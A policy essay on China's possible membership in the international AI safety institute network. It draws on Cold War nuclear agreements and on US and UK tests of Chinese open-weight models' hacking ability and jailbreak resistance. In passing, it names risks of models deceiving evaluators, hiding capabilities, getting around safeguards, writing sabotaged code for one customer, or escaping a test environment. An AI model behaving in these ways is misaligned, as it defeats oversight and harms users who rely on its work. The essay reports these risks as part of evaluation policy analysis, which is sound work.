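According to both accounts, the Americans could do it because preventing an accidental war was plainly good for both countries and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

When China asked in the 1990s for information to help it develop its own locks, the Clinton administration refused, believing that the answer would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. The purpose was as good as in 1962, but American engineers had since built the locks much deeper into the weapons, so nobody could explain the locks without also explaining some of the weapons' design.

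American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did work together on less sensitive matters. Their exchange began in 1994 and dealt largely with guarding and tracking nuclear material so that nobody could steal any unnoticed. Learning these skills doesn't teach anyone how to build a better warhead. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for this work at an institute in Beijing.

The exchange ended in 1999 anyway. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox had accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and laboratory contacts with China became very hard to defend in Washington. The best-known theft the committee alleged, of information on the W-88 warhead, had happened before the exchange began, so the exchange can't have caused it. A comparable programme with Russia, which also started in 1994, lasted until 2005.

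I would not lean on these cases too heavily, one might say, and a few episodes from one country's history are indeed thin evidence.

They do suggest that a good purpose is not enough to justify sharing safety knowledge, which must also be sufficiently separate from the dangerous part of the technology. AI is the harder case because some safety techniques also make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improves both its behaviour and its performance.

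An unrelated scandal ended the laboratory exchange, despite careful limits on what the scientists discussed. The distillation dispute could end a joint AI test in the same way, even if the test involved no distilled models.

### Core members, associates and observers

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership to avoid a choice between admitting China fully and shutting it out. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Organization for Standardization already use some form of tiered membership.

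Core members would be countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, and would need strong cybersecurity in return. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers could be governments, companies, universities or individuals, and would contribute expertise to particular groups or projects.

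China could take part at two levels. As an associate, its government could work with the other members on shared interests, and core members would not have to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. If core members found that too much, they could admit individual Chinese institutions or scientists as observers. Besides the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, Adan and colleagues suggest Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, whose leaders have repeatedly spoken about extreme risks from AI. They also name individuals, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

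The two technical bodies would bring their own evaluation tools. The Shanghai laboratory built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark that covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT runs evaluations on its own platform, Fangsheng.

Adan and colleagues proposed their membership tiers before CnAISDA existed, and its creation makes the tiers harder to apply. Beijing can now point to a body that it presents as China's safety institute and ask why China isn't a core member. The real reason would be geopolitics, which the proposal allows as grounds for associate status. But Kenya helped found the network without having an institute. Applied strictly in 2024, the criteria would have made Kenya an associate too, so the members would have had to either demote it or explain why it could vote when China could not.

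Chinese officials would have good reason to turn down associate status. They complain about small circles, and as associates they would work in one without a vote. China also has its own organisation, WAICO, so it would gain little from junior membership in another.

China could accept observer status more easily for a laboratory than for its government, because the state would not formally take the lower rank. This arrangement will bother some current members, because CAICT is part of China's industry ministry and admitting it as a technical observer would indirectly bring in the government. Members could prefer universities, but the people there may know less about how Chinese regulators test models.

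American objections would go further. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, claims that China has consistently enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. The network imposes almost no obligations, but a Chinese observer, like any other, could still listen carefully and contribute nothing. Members could guard against this by requiring each participant to submit its own test results before seeing anyone else's, which would also make the comparison more honest.

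Washington's attitude may matter more than the details of any membership tier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected CnAISDA to struggle to work with the United States, partly because CAISI's future was uncertain and partly because the Trump administration cared more about AI's opportunities than its dangers. CAISI has survived, and the administration has since taken more interest in testing. But the administration also wants the network to counter authoritarian influence, and would probably oppose even a modest role for a Chinese institution.

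The other members might not need to wait for American agreement. Adan and colleagues propose single-project working groups and think these would suit Chinese research institutions particularly well. If the cooperation goes badly, it ends with the project, and nobody has to expel a member. The network's third joint test went ahead without the United States, so a small project among willing institutes would not be a big change. Members would still have to follow American export rules, which would rule out technology transfers to the Beijing Academy, for instance.

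Singapore would be a natural host because it led much of the network's joint testing and has already brought the two Chinese bodies into its work. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Meng Ling Yu of the Shanghai laboratory and Hu Naying of CAICT alongside people from two network members, the EU's AI Office and South Korea's institute, and from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Being listed together is far from running a joint test, but it shows that these institutions can appear in the same document without causing a diplomatic crisis.

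A project could also run outside the network. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues published in August 2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. A university in Singapore and one in Shanghai could test the same open-weight model on harmless questions and exchange their logs without anyone having to decide China's membership status.

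## Whether Chinese models can be tested, and their developers influenced, from outside

At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The American and British institutes have tested several of these models and published detailed results, so China's absence from the network has not kept them from learning what a Chinese model can do after its release. They know much less about what happens before release, and it is doubtful that joining the network would change how Chinese developers behave.

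### American tests of Chinese models

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, outside the network's joint exercises. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with leading American ones and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

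The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated company had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is mainly a warning for small, badly protected businesses.

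Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July, is much fuller. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

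| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
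| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score almost the same on the well-known science and mathematics questions, but their scores differ widely on hacking and on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI also checked GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a published jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to build an attack with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

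SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a harsher result. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings on hacking may well be compatible, since GLM-5.2 seems to respond to how malicious a request sounds. But two regulators who each read a different one would get rather different ideas of the model.

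In May, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing the model about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.5, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI uses a method from school testing to convert benchmark scores into a lag in months. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five subjects equal weight, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5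 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about fourteen times as high. The lag is the time since American models reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, which they did roughly when OpenAI released GPT-5.

CAISI had also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The series began that September with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models were more expensive to use, were far easier to hijack or jailbreak, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

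### How far to trust the scores

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, whereas CAISI's put it eight months behind. They used different benchmarks. CAISI says it chose its set before seeing any results, as it should, and some of its tasks are private, so no developer could have trained on them. But outsiders can't rerun private tests such as PortBench, where DeepSeek has one of its worst results, so a sceptic in Beijing has to trust CAISI's score.

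CAISI is also not neutral, because its evaluations serve the US government's AI Action Plan, which, as Digital Watch notes, aims to secure American leadership as well as to assess foreign models. That is a reason to check its results, though they have not always favored American companies. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, after finding DeepSeek's earlier models more expensive than American ones.

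The American models also had an advantage in the capability tests, because their developers had switched off their outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, so that they would refuse less. This is sensible for measuring the gap between the two countries' best systems. It is less useful for judging what a criminal could do with them, because the public can use the American models only with those filters on, while someone running GLM-5.2 at home can remove its safeguards altogether.

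Two Chinese models did at least as well as the best closed American model tested by the Israeli company A Security, which published its results on 23 November 2026. The company planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several web applications and had each model drive its four-agent attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the vulnerabilities per run. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, found 86 per cent and was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once in three runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models, also found 86 per cent per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models all came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test does not show how Anthropic's models compare, and the attack system may suit some models better than others. Still, the claim that China is "eight months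 behind" should be limited to the tests it is based on.

### Four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The main evidence comes from 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

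The models did worse on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was behind the frontier even when it was new. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks to test on. Taken at face value, though, the result puts DeepSeek further behind the frontier than the range most readers will remember.

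UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest how much this can matter, since the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published. The British study also does not cover biology or any other danger.

Estimates of the wider gap vary more. CNAS puts it at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese edition of the CNAS report. Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

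UK AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare. If a closed American model gains a dangerous skill today, defenders have perhaps half a year before an open model has the same skill without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and its study can't predict how soon an open model will match them.

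### What outsiders can't see

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, monitor everyone who runs them or ban a user, so testing is most useful before publication, but most foreign tests come afterwards. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. By then, people had been able to download the model for a month. According to Huxiu, CNAS wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That would help companies decide whether to use the model, but it wouldn't stop people from downloading it before the assessment came out.

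Some Chinese developers have begun to leave a gap between releasing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. CAISI and UK AISI tested the hosted version and published their result on the 23rd, so Moonshot had up to four days to read it before giving up control of the model. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Foreign institutes can test a hosted model during such a delay, but they can't make a Chinese company wait longer if the result is bad.

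Outsiders also can't watch a model being trained. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the training done after a base model is built. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles its score on tests of exploiting flaws. The July tests of GLM-5.2 therefore measured what the model could do as published, not what any skilled team with the weights and enough computing power could have trained it to do.

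Outsiders cannot download some Chinese models, and can test them only through a service that the developer controls and can cut off. ByteDance, one of the most influential Chinese AI companies, publishes only some of its models. Moonshot's technicians said in May that their research team preferred open release but their marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models (The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*).

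Beijing could make this more common. In July 2026, Chinese regulators, led by the commerce ministry, were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China (Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*). By late October, the consultancy Concordia AI was telling its newsletter readers that "new AI export controls" did not mean the end of open-weight release (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). If Concordia is right, foreign institutes will keep most of the access they have now. If the best models do stay in China, the case for including Chinese evaluators gets stronger, because only they could test those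 models.

Tests may also miss some faults in a model that anyone can download. In a joint report with other members of Congress in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model might, for example, write sound code in every test but flawed code for one customer. The report argues for building American alternatives to Chinese models, so the committee has a reason to stress the risks of Chinese ones, but tests could miss such faults in a model from any country.

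The last gap is in learning about incidents. If an unreleased Chinese model broke out of its test environment, foreign institutes would know only if the company or the Chinese government told them.

Joining the network would fill few of these gaps, because members don't use it to share unreleased models or incident warnings. A Chinese institute with early access to Chinese models could tell its partners what it found, but it would need permission from the developer and probably from the government. The US government has hesitated to give even British testers early access to American models, and the Chinese government is unlikely to be more willing to share Chinese ones.

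### Chinese rules on severe risks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has strong power over Chinese developers through its algorithm registry, which Elmgren and Guest call a quasi-licensing regime. But in July 2026 the authorities still used their power mostly to control content, and paid much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

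China addresses severe AI risks mainly in guidance rather than binding rules. The regulator has been slow to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and works through a standards committee, TC260, which updates an AI Safety Governance Framework each year (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 version came with growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The third version, of 14 September 2026, goes further and includes risks that a British or American evaluator could have listed: models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do, according to the news site Arab48.

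Such warnings may not reach the rules that companies must follow. An early draft of a TC260 standard for testing generative AI mentioned deception and biological weapons. When officials began turning it into a more authoritative national standard, their first draft left those risks out (IAPS). A major state-affiliated think tank has since acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thinks the danger is unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). The same think tank, working outside the international network, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, which is close to what CAISI found in GLM-5.2.

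The most promising development for the network is TC260's new working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and is one of CnAISDA's leaders. One of the vice-chairs, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). TC260 has also published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents, which the network's next guidance will cover (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

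If a Chinese institution joined the network, Zhou or someone close to him would be a natural delegate, and he has a way to turn discussions of test methods into a Chinese standard. This is perhaps the best argument I can find that membership could change what Chinese developers do. TC260 can copy published guidance without leaving Beijing, but mutual recognition also requires the agreement of a foreign body.

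### What Chinese companies test and publish

The tests that the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published with their 2025 risk framework covered subjects that Chinese evaluators had hardly tested before, such as strategic deception and help with biological or chemical weapons. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the tests as converging with British and American work. Concordia AI has since built a platform that tracks such risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August its measures of risk rose severalfold, and several models crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI).

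The companies publish few safety results. According to Arab48, which cites Reuters, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models and versions that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings, such as how often a model gave harmful answers, and did not apply a main model's result to its smaller versions, so the percentage may make the companies' practice look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis also warns that the lack of a published result does not prove that a model went untested. DeepSeek, for instance, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a general document, but gives no results that a reader could match to a particular release.

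Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so some buyers got their first detailed figures from CAISI, part of a foreign government.

Z.ai then handled GLM-5.3 differently, delaying the release of the weights and restricting the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI has also reported that ByteDance has a new safety department and that Kimi's developer has taken steps to curb offensive hacking.

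CAISI published its criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards a month before Z.ai announced the delay, so foreign testing may have had some influence. But Z.ai said the reason was the new model's hacking ability, and the company may also have been considering Chinese regulators. Graham Webster of Stanford concludes that officials in Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk (Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). They may view later models differently. The government may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Whatever the cause, Z.ai changed its practice while China was outside the network.

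American policy may also be making Chinese safety testing worse in a way that joining the network would not fix. Several people told the Asia Society's analysts that US limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety tests, though these people have an interest in saying so. The analysts also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own, so they would probably use any extra computing power for something else.

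### Developers in member countries

American and European developers publish more about safety than Chinese ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows safety frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. But METR's list includes G42, from the United Arab Emirates, which is not in the network either, so a developer can evidently write such a policy without its government being a member.

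Developers in member countries test their models mostly because of national law, government pressure and their own promises, and the following arrangements would exist even if the network had never met. The voluntary American process that began with Trump's June 2026 executive order is classified, concentrates on hacking and has reportedly left out open-source models so far. No single agency is in charge of model evaluation or release decisions (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The UK AI Security Institute has a research agreement directly with Google DeepMind. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to base decisions about developing or releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations.

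Western countries' membership in the network has not kept their developers' safety promises firm either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk is tolerable, because the developers use words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

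Some of those companies made their restraint conditional on what competitors do, so China's absence also does harm in a less obvious way. An American company that can't tell whether Chinese developers test carefully can use that as an excuse to test less itself. Credible Chinese test results would weaken that excuse, and membership in the network might make those results more credible. But the companies compete mostly with each other, so I doubt such results would lead them to restore their old pledges.

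### Evidence that would settle it

The network's published guidance is for third-party evaluators, so in China it applies more to CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI than to the developers. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), which are a good place to check whether it follows the guidance. If CAICT logs runs and improves elicitation as the guidance recommends, and companies such as Z.ai start publishing results in that form, then China's absence does little harm on this point. If CAICT rejects the guidance because China had no part in writing it, that would support the case for membership, but membership wouldn't help if the reason is that CAICT prefers to test political content.

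A joint test of a Chinese model could show more, especially during a delay like the two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Z.ai could let the Shanghai laboratory and UK AISI test its next model during a similar delay and publish both sets of scores. Suppose both teams found that the model could attack well-defended companies. If Z.ai then withheld the weights, after ignoring similar warnings from foreign testers alone, this would be the first case of Chinese participation changing a developer's decision. If it published the weights on schedule, the obstacle would be the company or its regulators, and China's joining the network would not remove it.

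## Nuclear agreements that included or left out key states

Nobody has yet run such a joint test on a Chinese model, so the best evidence on what happens when a major power stays outside comes from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record. China stayed out of most Cold War nuclear agreements and later joined several, so we can compare its conduct before and after joining.

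Four questions help in comparing these agreements with each other and with the network:

- Could the state outside defeat the agreement's purpose on its own?
- Did it join later, and if so, why?
- Did the agreement verify that members kept their promises?
- Did it ask members to restrain themselves, or only to exchange knowledge?

Whether an agreement requires restraint matters most for the network, because an outsider that keeps building a weapon gains on members that have given it up. If members only exchange test methods, an outsider gains no such advantage, and the members lose only what it could have contributed.

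### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the signatories' lead, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France, which already had the bomb, also refused to sign. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, records that France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

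The absence of France and China did not defeat the purpose of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The three original signatories had exploded more than 400 bombs in the atmosphere, while France and China together exploded about 60 after 1963. The treaty largely ended the problem of radioactive fallout, according to Ringdal and colleagues. Neither France nor China has ever joined, so if the signatories had waited for them, there might still be no treaty.

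France and China never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the court ruled the next year that France's public promises to end atmospheric testing were binding. China promised in March 1986 not to test in the atmosphere again, more than five years after its last such test. Outside pressure and better techniques for testing underground probably influenced both countries more than the treaty did.

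The treaty had no verification regime and was easy to sign partly because it required so little. The signatories kept testing underground. An American test in Alaska in 1971 had a yield of nearly five megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The omission of underground tests limited the treaty's effect on the arms race more than the absence of two nuclear powers did.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan

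Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else build them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. No inspectors check whether the nuclear powers keep their promise not to help others.

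China and France qualified as nuclear powers under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not join it until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. China made no such promise and condemned the treaty as discriminatory.

China's help to Pakistan is the best historical example of an outsider doing harm. The US State Department concluded in 1983 that China had assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, later wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, enough for two bombs. China denies helping Pakistan to build the bomb, and Khan is not a very reliable source. But when Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, it handed over a warhead design of Chinese origin that it had obtained from Khan's smuggling network, so a design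 that China gave to Pakistan had evidently reached Libya.

So China could defeat the treaty's purpose in a particular case, though it couldn't make the whole treaty fail. Supporters of Chinese membership in the AI network can fairly cite this, because a dangerous open-weight model could spread in much the same way, and faster.

China joined the treaty for several reasons. It had already joined the IAEA in 1984, when it wanted foreign help with nuclear power. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it needed to repair its reputation. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Two months later the Chinese premier, Li Peng, told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided in principle to join. China also entered as a recognised nuclear power, the highest status the treaty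 offers. The associate membership that Adan and colleagues proposed for China in the AI network would be much less attractive.

Joining did not immediately change how Chinese companies behaved. In the mid-1990s, a state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory that was not open to international inspection. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist uninspected facilities. In 1997 it issued rules on nuclear exports and assured Washington that it would not start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The United States then put into effect a 1985 agreement that allowed American companies to sell nuclear technology to China.

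The largest improvement therefore came four or five years after China joined the treaty, and followed a bargain with Washington. This supports the view that other channels matter more than membership. But American diplomats could complain about the magnets partly because China had promised, by joining, not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Membership in the AI network would not give diplomats a similar promise to cite, because its members make no comparable commitment.

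### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to agree on what they would not sell. Seven states began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

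The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included France, although it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a French company could have sold whatever the others refused to sell. They included the Soviet Union, their main adversary, for the same reason. China exported little nuclear technology at the time, so its absence did little to weaken the group. The founders chose members by what each could supply. By that standard, the AI network should include China, whose open-weight models already have users all over the world.

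When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had become a significant exporter and wanted more nuclear trade. The group does not carry out inspections. Its members had agreed in 1992 not to sell reactors to a non-nuclear-weapon state, as defined by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless international inspectors could visit all its nuclear facilities. Pakistan doesn't allow that, but China has continued to build reactors there. Chinese officials say an agreement from before 2004 covers the sales, while the United States has disputed that it covers the later reactors. Inspectors do visit the Chinese-built reactors, so the sales, if they break the rules at all, are a much less serious violation than supplying a bomb design.

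Membership also gave China a veto, because the group decides by consensus. Since 2016 China has used that veto to keep India out, on the grounds that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several other members have also had doubts about India, but they would probably have been easier to persuade. The dispute is the best historical support for the warning that a larger AI network would be slower, at least at approving guidance.

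### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was never a party to the treaty. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and kept visiting its bases until 2001.

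China's absence made little difference for most of the treaty's life, because its main purpose was to remove missiles that threatened Europe and the Soviet Union. China then built up the kind of missiles that the two parties had given up. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to accept the same limits, but China did not. In 2017 the admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific said that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member.

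When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he complained about both Russia and China. The formal notice in February 2019 was based on Russia's violation, a banned cruise missile that the United States had objected to for years. The treaty ended that August. Russia's missile was enough to justify leaving, but China's absence from the treaty gave American officials a reason not to try harder to save it. Even if Russia had complied fully, the treaty would have barred the United States from missiles that China had.

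American AI companies have used similar reasoning to weaken their promises to pause, pointing to competitors who made no such promise. Like the INF Treaty, an agreement that limited AI development in America and Europe but not in China might work for years and then lose support as China caught up. That is a strong argument for including China in any future agreement on limits, but the network doesn't set any limits that China could undermine.

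### Seismologists in Geneva

A committee of seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 resembles the network more than any of these treaties does. It exchanged measurements, argued over methods and ran joint tests, but it could not give orders to any government.

The committee worked on how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, which the treaty of 1963 had left out. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so verification required telling the two apart from far away. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had first met to discuss this in 1958. They considered a worldwide system of about 170 monitoring posts, but some events would still have been ambiguous. The Soviet side estimated that 20 such events a year would need inspection, and the American side estimated 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). The disagreement mattered politically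 because more ambiguous events meant more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

Occasional meetings continued until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that such meetings would never produce much and that experts needed a standing group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva (now the Conference on Disarmament) created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

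The United States attended the first session that August, but the Soviet Union did not, according to Console, an Italian seismologist who was a member of the group from the beginning. The group therefore started without one side of the rivalry it most needed to bridge. Soviet experts and several from allied countries had joined by the end of the fourth session a year later, but China and France were still absent.

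### Two levels of data

The experts divided the data into two levels. At Level I, every station would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. At Level II, a station would send the full recording of a particular event if a government asked for it. Level I resembles the score from an AI evaluation, and Level II resembles the log that another team needs to find out why it got a different score.

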